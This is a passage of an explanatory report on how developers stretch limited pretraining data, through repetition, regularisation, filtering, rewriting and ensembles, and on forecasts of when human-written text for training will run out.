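where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to the results. A larger model has more room to memorise, and a larger corpus is harder to memorise. They fitted the penalty to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs on between 50 million and 6 billion unique tokens.

They then compared the formulas by training the model that each one predicts to be best for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They measured each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of next tokens it is choosing between.

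| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 0.7 billion | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

A larger model and fewer epochs worked best, although Muennighoff and colleagues had advised putting slightly more of any extra compute into epochs than into parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the starting formula, which the earlier team took from the Chinchilla experiments instead of fitting it to their own single-epoch runs. After Lovelace and colleagues refitted it, the two sets of results agreed.

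Other experiments on whether large models tolerate less repetition seem to contradict one another. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, attribute most of the disagreement to what each experiment held constant. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion when they kept the corpus the same, but hardly changed when the corpus grew along with the model.

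In their main experiment, on models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. They also measured how many epochs it takes before repeated tokens are worth, on average, only half as much as fresh ones:

critical number of epochs ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D is the number of tokens seen in training, including repeats. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives about 5.5 epochs, and at 300 tokens per parameter, about 10.6. Overtrained models should therefore tolerate more repetition, which helps developers who make small models that are cheap to run.

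Applying the formula to a frontier model is risky. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 673 tokens per active parameter, for which the formula would give about 13 epochs. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters lowers the ratio to about 21 tokens per parameter and the result to between five and six epochs. Which result is right can't be settled by experiments on small dense models.

The order of the repeats matters too. With the same number of tokens and epochs, training on one portion of the corpus several times before starting the next raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a very large difference for models of this kind. Leaving a long gap before repeating a document is much safer.

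### Stronger regularisation

Developers can also make memorising harder, usually with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step so that a parameter stays large only if many examples support it. Most developers use a setting of 0.1, which suits a single pass over a huge corpus. Lovelace and colleagues found that a setting of 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%. The higher setting made models slightly worse when they saw their text only once, so it helps only when a developer has a lot of compute relative to its data.

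In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried to get the lowest possible loss from 200 million tokens of web text, treating compute as unlimited. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. After they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together, larger models always did better. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value.

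Training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions helped more. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so the average makes fewer mistakes. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Combining ensembles with larger models should match the loss that the ordinary recipe would reach with 5.17 times as much data, even though that recipe already repeats its text.

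The 5.17-fold gain is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models, and even the finite runs used a lot of compute. By the 6ND formula, training one model of 1.4 billion parameters for eight epochs on 200 million tokens takes about 1,100 times the compute that the Chinchilla rule would use for that much text. Training an ensemble multiplies the compute again. However, the final model can take much less compute to run than the ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained a single model of 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

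The method has also worked on specialised text. In continued training of an existing model on mathematics, an ensemble that repeated 4 billion tokens did better than the standard procedure did on all 73 billion. A laboratory is more likely to pay to use the method on a small, valuable collection than on its whole corpus.

### Do diffusion models use repeated text better?

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion language model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. The training program hides different tokens on every pass, so a repeated document still gives the model a new task, which should make the document harder to memorise.

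*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares diffusion and autoregressive models on repeated data and finds that diffusion does better, but it uses the ordinary weight decay of 0.1 for both. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with stronger settings in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, training models with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens.

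| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Diffusion was clearly ahead at the usual setting, but strong weight decay removed its lead. The small autoregressive lead in the second row doesn't prove that autoregressive models are better, because only an upper limit on a diffusion model's loss can be calculated, and the true loss may be lower. Results at 140 and 664 million parameters were also close. Most of diffusion's reported advantage probably came from comparing it with autoregressive models that were overfitting.

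Hiding tokens at random still helps a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary autoregressive models with strong weight decay and showed them each text twice, once intact and once with some tokens hidden. Loss fell at every size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique data, but the method uses roughly twice the compute per step.

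### Mixing scarce text with plentiful text

Developers are more often short of one kind of text, such as German or mathematics, than of text overall. If they have plenty of general web text, they can repeat the scarce kind many more times than they could repeat a whole corpus.

For *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters on mixtures of scarce and plentiful data. In the main experiments, they combined 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with unlimited English. The best number of passes over the German text rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. The usual advice is about four passes when the whole corpus is repeated. They found similar patterns for French, Swahili, mathematics and scientific papers.

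The number of passes depends on the share of training that a developer gives to the scarce text:

passes = share of training × total training tokens ÷ unique scarce tokens

For example, the model with 539 million parameters did best when German made up 1.9% of its training data. That was 1 billion of about 54 billion tokens, or 20 passes over a collection of 50 million German tokens. The fresh English text between the repeats seems to keep the model from memorising the German.

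Developers who run short of text can also add code. In one experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's English training data with Python code, and its average score on 19 language tasks didn't fall. They suggested doubling a text corpus with code and then repeating the result four times, for eight times as many useful tokens. Developers have largely used up this extra supply since 2023. Code is now a standard part of training data, and the Olmo 3 team had to repeat its code about three times.

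### When to loosen the filter

If a developer has only enough compute to train once on the excellent text that a strict filter keeps, it should use that filter. As its compute grows, it has to repeat that text more often, and eventually the model learns less from another repeat than it would from new text of middling quality.

A hypothetical developer can work out where this happens. Suppose a strict filter keeps 1 trillion tokens, and a loose one keeps 5 trillion that are worth, on average, 0.7 as much. The formula for effective data, with R* at 15, then gives the following amounts in trillions of top-quality tokens:

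| Training tokens | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 trillion | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| 15 trillion | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 30 trillion | 13.8 | 18.4 |

The strict filter is better up to about 15 trillion training tokens, after which the loose one is better. Under the square-root rule, a developer that quadruples its compute goes from 15 to 30 trillion tokens, so a filter that was right for one generation of models may be too strict for the next.

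Developers can repeat the best documents often and the middling ones rarely, rather than use one threshold for everything. In this example, the 4 trillion tokens that only the loose filter accepts are worth about 0.63 each. From about the ninth pass onwards, adding them is better than repeating the excellent text again. The Olmo 3 team did something similar when it repeated its best web pages up to seven times.

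Experiments show the same crossover on a much smaller scale. Sedova and colleagues used a classifier to rank the documents in the DCLM web corpus and treated the best 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% as the scarce set, adding the rest of the corpus as plentiful text. The top 1% held 26 million tokens and the top 20% held 982 million. The top 5% gave the lowest loss for training runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, and the top 10% was better for longer runs. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%.

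The loose filter achieved lower loss even though the test favoured the strict one. The test measured loss on the examples of good writing used to train the classifier, which the top 1% of documents should resemble most. But a run of 30 billion tokens that draws a tenth of its text from 26 million tokens goes through them about 115 times, far beyond the point where repetition helps. As Sedova and colleagues note, Goyal and colleagues had already concluded in 2024 that the benefit of filtering depends on the compute budget.

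A strict filter can still be the better choice when it requires less repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the quarter of their documents that a language model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. This left 44 billion tokens, which they used almost twice to fill an 84-billion-token run, and scores improved. Removing duplicates left only 21 billion tokens, which they used four times, and scores didn't improve.

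### Rewriting the text

The third option is to have a language model produce new documents from existing ones. It can rephrase a document, keeping the content but changing the wording, or turn it into something different, such as a set of questions and answers, a tutorial, a table or a worked explanation. The model being trained then gets the same facts in several forms, so memorising one wording no longer helps it much.

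Rewriting also takes compute. For each new token, the rewriter processes about one token of the original and generates one token, which takes roughly 4 operations per parameter of the rewriter. Training on the new token takes 6 operations per parameter of the model being trained. If the two models are the same size, rewriting adds two-thirds to the compute used for each rewritten token. If the rewriter is much smaller, rewriting adds very little.

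In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) include the compute used for rewriting when they calculate how much of a corpus to rewrite. In their first set of experiments, original text was plentiful and a model with 1.7 billion parameters did the rewriting. The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. They checked the 32% figure by training models with 22 billion parameters on different shares of rewritten text. The model trained on 32% did best, averaging 0.983 bits per byte on 16 kinds of text, compared with 1.061 for original text alone.

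At least some of the larger model's gain probably came from what the rewriter had learned from its own training data, and rewriting itself may not be the main cause. A third of the average improvement came from one source, a collection of computer code. The original corpus, FineWeb-Edu, contains little code, but the rewriter had been trained on a lot of it. On ordinary web text from the C4 corpus, the two models were practically equal, at 0.828 and 0.827.

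Their second set of experiments is more useful for a developer that is short of text and already has the best model available. They fixed the corpus at 5 billion tokens, trained a rewriter on those tokens, and taught it to follow instructions with 7 million tokens of examples from a stronger model. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mix of original and rewritten text. This worked better than repetition alone at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters.

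The gap between repeating and rewriting was large when compute was plentiful. With enough compute for 24 epochs, a 3-billion-parameter model that only repeated the originals ended at 1.512 bits per byte, though its best saved version reached 1.241. The best mixture, with 71% rewritten text, reached about 1.165. On question answering, however, repeating the originals was still better with enough compute for up to six epochs. Rewriting also helped less when the originals came from DCLM, which suggests that a better corpus leaves less to gain.

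### Training the rewriter to be faithful

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, go further and train the rewriter specifically to rewrite. They reward it for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that the model in training has not yet learned. Whenever that model stops improving, they update the rewriter and have it rewrite the originals again. The table shows how much fresh text, used once, would have produced the same average score on nine tests.

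| Model | Original tokens | Worth when repeated | Worth with rewriting | Rewriting compared with the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 43-fold |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 26-fold |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 18-fold |

Rewriting the text made it 3.4 to 5.2 times as valuable as repeating it did. The largest model had the smallest relative gain, so these multiples aren't a reliable guide for models hundreds of times larger.

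The measure also favors rewriting. Once a small model has been trained on tens of billions of tokens, more text hardly raises its scores, so a difference of one percentage point can correspond to a great many tokens. Many of the rewritten documents are also questions and answers, like most of the tests. The 1.1-billion-parameter model beat one trained on fresh text by 5 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but trailed it by more than 3 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. Its loss on ordinary web text was still lower than with repetition, so it had learned more than the format of the tests.

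Keeping the rewrites faithful to the source made a big difference. Training raised the share of the rewriter's questions and answers that were faithful from 35% to 96%. When Yu and Xiong left out the reward for faithfulness, the gain over repetition at 400 million parameters fell from 5.2-fold to 2.1-fold. The gain was still 4.8-fold when they started the rewriter from their own small model instead of one trained elsewhere, so knowledge borrowed from that outside model explains only a small part of it. Other outside models still helped to score the rewrites, however.

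### Where the gains stop

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) predicts that paraphrasing will become useless for models with 7 billion parameters or more, the most pessimistic forecast for rewriting. The prediction extrapolates from models with 14 to 600 million parameters, trained on between 30 million and 30 billion fresh tokens plus either repeats or paraphrases. The gains from both methods reached a ceiling, which was lower for larger models and for models that already had more fresh text per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio, paraphrasing was better below about 50 million parameters and repetition was better above about 190 million. The same extrapolation suggests that four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters.

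Roberts and colleagues dispute this and point to their 22-billion-parameter model, which did better with rewritten text. But that model had unlimited original text, and the rewriter had extra knowledge of code, so the result doesn't show whether paraphrases can extend a small corpus. They tested that question only on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

The pessimistic forecast is also open to doubt. Qin and colleagues estimated the value of repeats by inverting a fitted formula, and small errors in the formula can become large errors in the estimated number of tokens. Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs directly with measured single-epoch runs and found the opposite trend, with repeats worth more as training tokens per parameter increased. An extrapolation from 600 million parameters to 7 billion is too uncertain to guide a frontier laboratory.

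In several experiments, rewritten text worked best when mixed with original text. Roberts and colleagues report that Kang and colleagues, who trained over a thousand models in 2025, got the best results from rephrasing with about 30% synthetic text, and that rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. Roberts and colleagues also describe an experiment in which mathematics text written by a model with 123 billion parameters stopped producing gains at around 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of DeepSeek's corpus. Mathematics and code are partial exceptions, because the best share of rewritten text for those subjects rose to 100% in the experiments with an outside rewriter.

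### Model collapse

If models learn from text that other models wrote, errors could build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024, calling it model collapse. In Yu and Xiong's summary, repeated training on synthetic data erodes the tails of the distribution, meaning the rare facts, words and styles.

This can happen even if every model is perfect. Suppose a fact appears in one of 10,000 documents. A model learns exactly how common it is and writes 10,000 new documents, which become the next model's entire corpus. On average, one of them will contain the fact, but the chance that none do is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn it. After five generations, about 73% of such facts would have vanished. Real models lose rare material faster because they tend to overproduce common phrasings.

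This result depends on each generation's text replacing the previous corpus and on nobody bringing in outside information. Critics of the more alarming forecasts reply that developers don't work this way. If a developer keeps the human text and adds synthetic text to it, the rare fact stays in the corpus however many generations follow. It may make up a smaller share of the training mix, but the developer can correct that by repeating the human text.

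The rewriting experiments support this reply. When Yu and Xiong discarded earlier synthetic text at each round instead of adding to it, the gain over repetition fell from 5.2-fold to 2.8-fold. Starting each rewrite from a human document also limits how far the text can drift. When they sorted 500 originals into eight groups by meaning, 99% of their rewriter's versions stayed in the same group as the original, compared with 42% for an untrained rewriter. The rewrites were still slightly more predictable than human text, so even this careful process lost some variety.

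Deliberately rewriting text is therefore less dangerous than unknowingly collecting machine-written pages from the web. A developer can't tell what source such a page was based on, if any, and the page may be several generations removed from anything a person wrote.

### How far a fixed supply stretches

None of these papers tests all three methods together, so any combined figure is a rough guess. Suppose a developer loosens its filter enough to triple its text, which is then worth on average 0.7 times as much as the original selection, and trains on all of it four times, which is worth 3.7 times as much as one pass. The supply is then worth 3 × 0.7 × 3.7, or about 7.8 times as much as one pass over the original selection. If rewriting multiplied that by 1.7, half of the 3.4-fold gain that Yu and Xiong measured at 2 billion parameters, the total would be about 13-fold. If data needs grow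 2.24-fold a year, an eightfold increase in supply lasts about two and a half years and a 13-fold increase a little over three.

These gains overlap, because rewriting and regularisation both work partly by preventing the overfitting that repetition causes. A developer that already uses strong weight decay may gain less from rewriting than the experiments suggest. Many developers have also already made some of these gains. Nearly half of the K2-Horizon pretraining data is synthetic, for instance, so its developer can't count on the full benefit again.

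The extra compute differs a lot between methods:

- Loosening the filter costs almost nothing beyond the cleaning, since the developer has usually collected the rejected pages already.
- Four epochs use four passes' worth of compute for 3.7 passes' worth of learning, a loss of about 7%. At 16 epochs the developer pays for 16 passes and gets 10.5.
- For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, training and running the rewriter took 118 of 614 GPU-hours, or 19%. A 3-billion-parameter rewriter would add only about 4% to the cost of each rewritten token for a model with 49 billion active parameters, by the operation counts above.
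- Ensembles multiply the whole training cost by the number of models, which makes them the most expensive way to save data.

A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year will have enough for all of these methods except, perhaps, large ensembles. None of them adds many new subjects to the dataset, although a looser filter may let in a few that the strict one excluded, and a rewriting model from elsewhere may add some information from its own training data.

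## Which obstacle limits growth first, and what forecasters conclude

Build time, access and quality each limit the size of the next training dataset, and the tightest limit determines it. Suppose a developer has enough compute to train on 100 trillion tokens and is willing to use every text three times. Its pipeline could finish 40 trillion unique tokens before training starts, but the developer has only 30 trillion tokens of text that it has found, may use and considers good enough. The developer can therefore train the model on 90 trillion tokens, and adding more machines to clean data wouldn't increase that total.

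Now the developer loosens its filter and gets 45 trillion tokens of acceptable text. The pipeline can supply 40 trillion of them, enough for 120 trillion training tokens, so compute again limits the size of the run. A year later, with five times the compute, the developer wants 224 trillion training tokens, which requires about 75 trillion unique ones. The pipeline is now the limit, but doubling its speed would raise the supply only from 40 trillion to 45 trillion unique tokens, because there is no more acceptable text.

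The constraint can also differ by subject. One laboratory may be waiting for court records to be scanned, lack permission to use a newspaper, and have more ordinary English text than it needs.

### Signs that an outsider could look for

Developers rarely explain why a corpus is the size it is, but each constraint should leave different traces.

| Tightest limit | Token counts | What developers do |
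|---|---|---|
| Compute | Keep pace with compute | Spend little on data compared with chips |
| Build time | Lag behind compute, then catch up | Start training on unfinished corpora |
| Findable, permitted text | Unique tokens stall while tokens seen keep rising | Buy archives, sign licences, repeat text |
| Quality | Flatten although plenty of text remains unused | Filter harder, rewrite, pay experts |

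Of the three obstacles, construction time fits the evidence worst. No developer has disclosed a larger token count in the 20 months since the spring of 2025. That is at least twice as long as the known gaps between a model's newest training data and its release, so if construction time were the only thing delaying a larger dataset, it should have appeared by now.

There are clear signs that some kinds of findable text are scarce. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of books, newspapers sell OpenAI access that they refuse to others, and the Tamil project repeated most of its sources. But the Olmo 3 team wasn't short of every kind of text, since it repeated its mathematical pages while leaving out most of its cleaned general web documents.

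A shortage of high-quality data fits the evidence better. Token counts have flattened, nearly half of K2-Horizon's pretraining data is synthetic, and Mercor's revenue from expert work grew 70% in a year. In the podcast episode *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), Sebastian Bourgeaud, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini 3, discusses a move from "infinite data" to a data-limited regime, where choosing and measuring data matters as much as its volume.

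Researchers have changed their assumptions too. Kim and colleagues assume that compute grows much faster than web text, and Yu and Xiong write that compute is no longer the main bottleneck. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a benchmark called slowrun, which gives every entrant the same 100 million tokens of FineWeb and practically unlimited compute. These are reasons for doing the research, not measurements of what the large laboratories lack.

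Token counts could also have stayed flat for reasons other than a shortage of text. The models with disclosed counts used little more compute in 2026 than in 2024, and reinforcement learning (RL) has taken a growing share of training. DeepSeek raised its ratio of tokens to active parameters from one generation to the next, whereas a developer running short of tokens would probably lower that ratio by training larger models on the same text. Much of the spending on experts pays for RL tasks, which add skills that the web doesn't show but don't add to the supply of good prose.

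In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues noted that the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and said they would expect this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It has not reversed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, while Depue estimates that all developers together pay outside data vendors $7 billion a year.

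The comparison leaves out data work inside the laboratories. Vendors' revenues also include their margins and a good deal of non-expert work, as Forethought points out, so they overstate how much expert labour goes into the best models. Spending could also stay low during a real shortage if the missing data isn't for sale, so the absence of a reversal is only weak evidence that data isn't the constraint. A reversal would still be strong evidence that data is the constraint.

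### Epoch AI's forecast of 2024

The best-known forecast compares the supply of public human-written text with the amount developers will want. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate excludes text that is too poor to use and counts the rest more than once, because models can train on it repeatedly. Keeping a fifth of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times gives roughly the same result.

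The main chart in their paper shows a stock of about 400 trillion instead. The 300 trillion figure is apparently for 2024 and the 400 trillion figure for 2028, when demand catches up with supply. Growth of 7.5% a year, within the range the researchers assumed, would account for the increase. The difference hardly matters for the forecast, because datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would go from 300 trillion to 400 trillion in four months.

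Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training data in two ways. The first projection extends the historical growth of datasets and reaches 400 trillion tokens a little over four years after 2024. The second starts from a forecast of the compute used in the largest training runs, which accounts for limits on money, chips and electricity, and converts that compute into tokens with the Chinchilla rule. The two projections are close until about 2030, after which the compute-based one slows down.

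They then averaged the two projections with equal weight. For example, if one gave a 60% chance that datasets would be below a certain size in a given year and the other gave 40%, the combined chance would be 50%. In the combined projection, the median year in which a single training run uses the whole stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Overtraining would make the stock of data run out sooner. At five times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, a training run of only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use the whole stock, and this would happen in 2027. At 100 times the ratio, it would have happened in 2025. Meta overtrained its smallest Llama 3 model by close to that much, but nobody is known to have done so with a frontier model.

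Progress wouldn't stop as soon as developers had used the whole stock of text. They could keep adding parameters while the corpus stayed the same, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. In their simple model, the gains from this level off at about what a run with 100 times as much compute and enough data would achieve. Private messages and text on closed platforms might delay full use of the stock by about a year and a half. The researchers expected synthetic data, other kinds of data or more efficient training to overcome the shortage, partly because developers would invest more in them as text became scarcer.

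### How the forecast stands in December 2026

The 80% interval has just begun, but no disclosed training run is close to using the whole stock. The largest disclosed run used about 40 trillion tokens, which is 13% of the 300 trillion in the stock. If that count grew 2.24-fold a year from now on, it would reach 300 trillion in mid-2029.

Extrapolating from compute gives a similar result. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundredth of what the forecast requires for full use, and at Epoch AI's growth rate of fivefold a year, compute grows by a factor of 100 in 2.9 years. Counted from Grok 4's release in July 2025, that would put full use in the spring of 2028, almost exactly the forecast's median. Counted from today, assuming nobody has trained anything bigger, it would be the autumn of 2029. If half of the compute went to reinforcement learning, either date would be about five months later.

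The forecast has not yet been confirmed or refuted. Disclosed counts are somewhat below it, but the counts that matter are those of the laboratories with the most compute, which publish none. Rewriting text could also make the stock last longer than forecast, by about eight months if it made the text 1.7 times as useful for training.

Developers had clearly not run out of training material by April 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen3, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens as Llama 3. Three months earlier, Elon Musk had said that developers exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in 2024, as TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reports. Some of Qwen3's tokens were synthetic, so the increase doesn't show how much new human knowledge the corpus contained.

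Epoch AI's latest statement on the question is *AI in 2030*, from September 2025. It estimates that the training data of frontier language models has grown 2.7-fold a year, slightly faster than the 2024 paper found, and that general public text could plausibly run out before 2027. It also gives a looser date, before 2030. Most of the difference comes from its wide range for the stock of text, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in the middle of 2024, growth of 2.7-fold a year reaches 100 trillion in the autumn of 2026 and 1,000 trillion early in 2029. Text would therefore run out before 2027 only if the stock were at the bottom of that range and growth continued without interruption, and less than a month of 2026 is left. Epoch AI's newest releases, up to 3 December 2026, cover chips, spending and the abilities of models, and don't revise the forecast.

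*AI in 2030* is more optimistic about data of every kind and concludes that developers are unlikely to run out by 2030. Images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, which would cover almost three years of growth at 2.24-fold a year. But the 2024 paper concluded that the stocks of images and video were too small to prevent a bottleneck. Both conclusions depend on how many tokens of text an image is equivalent to, and nobody has shown that a model can learn law or chemistry from video at a useful rate.

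The other source is synthetic data, especially for reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model was trained to reason using tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, and that it generated trillions of tokens attempting to solve them. If developers shift further toward synthetic data, they will take longer to use up the stock.

Synthetic pretraining data would require more compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) makes a rough calculation for a model that reasons step by step to produce better text than it could write directly. Generating a whole corpus this way would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles in about five months, so the extra requirement would be manageable. It is unclear whether the method works for frontier pretraining, as no laboratory had shown this by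 2024.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* also compared data with other constraints and predicted that electricity would limit growth first, followed by chip production. This ranking depends on how useful images and video are for training. Chip production would allow a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, while the text of the indexed web alone would support only 8 × 10²⁸, less than a tenth as much. With images and video included, the limit set by data is somewhere between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP, so data could be the tightest constraint or the loosest.

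### The 20% estimate

Forecasters have considered running out of text much more likely than a resulting slowdown. In November 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, but gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. In 2023, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that scaling could stagnate for lack of data.

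The 20% came from a poll of some members of Epoch AI's team, so it records what a few well-informed people believed. The researchers combined the answers using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to high answers than an ordinary average does. For example, answers of 10% and 40% have a geometric mean of 20% and an ordinary average of 25%. The researchers didn't publish the individual answers, and because they didn't define a significant slowdown, the estimate would be hard to judge right or wrong even in 2040.

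It also measures growth in compute, not in datasets. Compute has kept growing fivefold a year since then. If developers ran out of text but kept spending as much, putting nearly all of it into reinforcement learning, the prediction of a slowdown would be false even though the shortage had changed how they train.

### Depue: coverage limits the automation of work

The more recent disagreement is more about what the tokens contain than how many there are. In July 2026, Depue argued that data coverage is now the binding constraint on automating the economy. On this view, the internet provided a one-time supply of data, and AI performs poorly mostly where the web has little relevant data because the records are private or expensive, or were never made.

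The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that today's pretraining and reinforcement learning can learn most office work if developers supply suitable data. The second is that a model's skill in a field depends mainly on how well the data covers that field. The third is that nobody should count on a sudden large gain in data efficiency, since fundamental advances are slow and unpredictable. If these assumptions hold, work gets automated only as fast as someone collects data about it. Filling the last few gaps in the data may be worth the most, because a dataset that takes a system from 99% of a job to the whole job can remove the need for a person.

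The weakest part of Depue's argument is the link between data coverage and skill. Depue believes that frontier models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if they had comparable data, but nobody has tested this. Programming also has tests that check an answer in seconds, while it may take years to find out whether an auditor's judgement was right. Depue can reply that a rubric or a test is itself data that developers can buy. Mercor's experience partly supports this, because its expert tasks raised a model's corporate law score a lot, though the score stayed below 30%.

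Readers of the essay challenged its assumption about efficiency. One noted that a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after a single shock, so today's models may need so much data because of a flaw in their design. Depue answers that no amount of efficiency can replace information that nobody wrote down. Another reader suggested getting around this with models that learn on the job, inside the company that owns the data, and send nothing back to the laboratory. The information would still have to come from the workplace, but developers would not need to collect it in advance.

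### Forethought: shortages slow an acceleration without preventing it

Forethought accepts much of this in its September 2026 essay. It writes that the limited quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from scaling pretraining, and that a shortage of good web text held back progress in 2025, though reinforcement learning made up for it. It adds that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because the web is full of code but contains little that shows how a good researcher chooses what to try.

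The essay's main claim is about what happens after AI systems match human researchers. They could then improve AI software, which would make them better researchers, and so on, in a feedback loop known as a software intelligence explosion. Better software achieves the same abilities with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse one corpus for any number of experiments, so the loop doesn't require a growing quantity of data. The essay argues that shortages in data quality and coverage would slow each step, but that later steps could still be faster than earlier ones.

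In its example, AI goes from human level to somewhat above it in four months, and from there to superintelligence in one. If a shortage makes every step take 50% longer, these become six months and six weeks, and progress still accelerates. This result depends on the shortage slowing both steps by the same proportion. If the first step took 1.5 times as long and the second took six times as long, both would take six months and progress would not accelerate.

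Forethought describes two shortages. Once models are better than the best experts, developers will have no better human work to copy. When AI invents new methods, it won't have millions of human-written posts and programs to learn them from, as it did for the old ones. Forethought expects similar difficulties at each step, since human work would be equally unavailable every time. That is plausible but untested. Checking the work of a system slightly better than any person may be much easier than checking the work of one that is far better.

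The weakest premise is that past progress in software will continue without the data that accompanied it. Forethought concedes that better data may account for a large part of measured algorithmic progress. If so, the historical trend is a weaker guide to a period when better data is harder to get. Forethought replies that developers have already come close to the level of the best experts in many fields, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect of scarcer data must be small. It also concedes that some software advances work only at larger scale, and that progress might be half as fast with training compute held constant. That could well prevent an acceleration, but Forethought counts it as a shortage of compute.

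A commenter on Forethought's newsletter argued that AI may need to learn from as few examples as people do before any acceleration can begin, because research taste has to keep up with a moving field. Today's models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person encounters in a lifetime. Forethought's position is that this gap makes AI research wasteful but doesn't prevent it, because many fast copies of an AI, constantly testing and checking, could match human researchers well before the gap closes.

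### Reed: the missing data comes only from deployment

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that a laboratory can get the data it needs for most work without deploying its models in the economy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. AI that improved itself in isolation would get better at its own tests and only seem to approach superintelligence.

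Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, but that for most jobs the web has descriptions and advice and no record of anyone doing the work. Training on it is therefore like learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. In Reed's view, greater efficiency can't help when there is no relevant data. Simulation can't help either, because its designers wouldn't know whether it was accurate, and because some information, such as what customers will pay for a new product, doesn't exist until someone offers them the product. Reed sees coding as the main exception, since the text of a program is the work itself and AI companies are their own customers.

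Some evidence supports the gap between tests and work. Reed notes that maintainers of the software used in SWE-Bench, a coding test, would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its overall index of capabilities. That result shows that high scores don't guarantee useful work, but it doesn't establish that only deployment can close the gap.

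Reed's rejection of simulation is the step most open to challenge, because it has to cover ways of learning as well as particular skills. Forethought replies that a training method may generalise very well even though the model it produces generalises badly. For example, a network that has learned chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero program learned both. Researchers could develop an efficient way of learning on mathematics and code, test it on unfamiliar digital tasks such as accounting software or a computer game, and keep whatever transferred. Reed doubts that anyone could pick the best method without trying it on a realistic range of problems. Neither essay settles the empirical question of whether digital tasks are varied enough.

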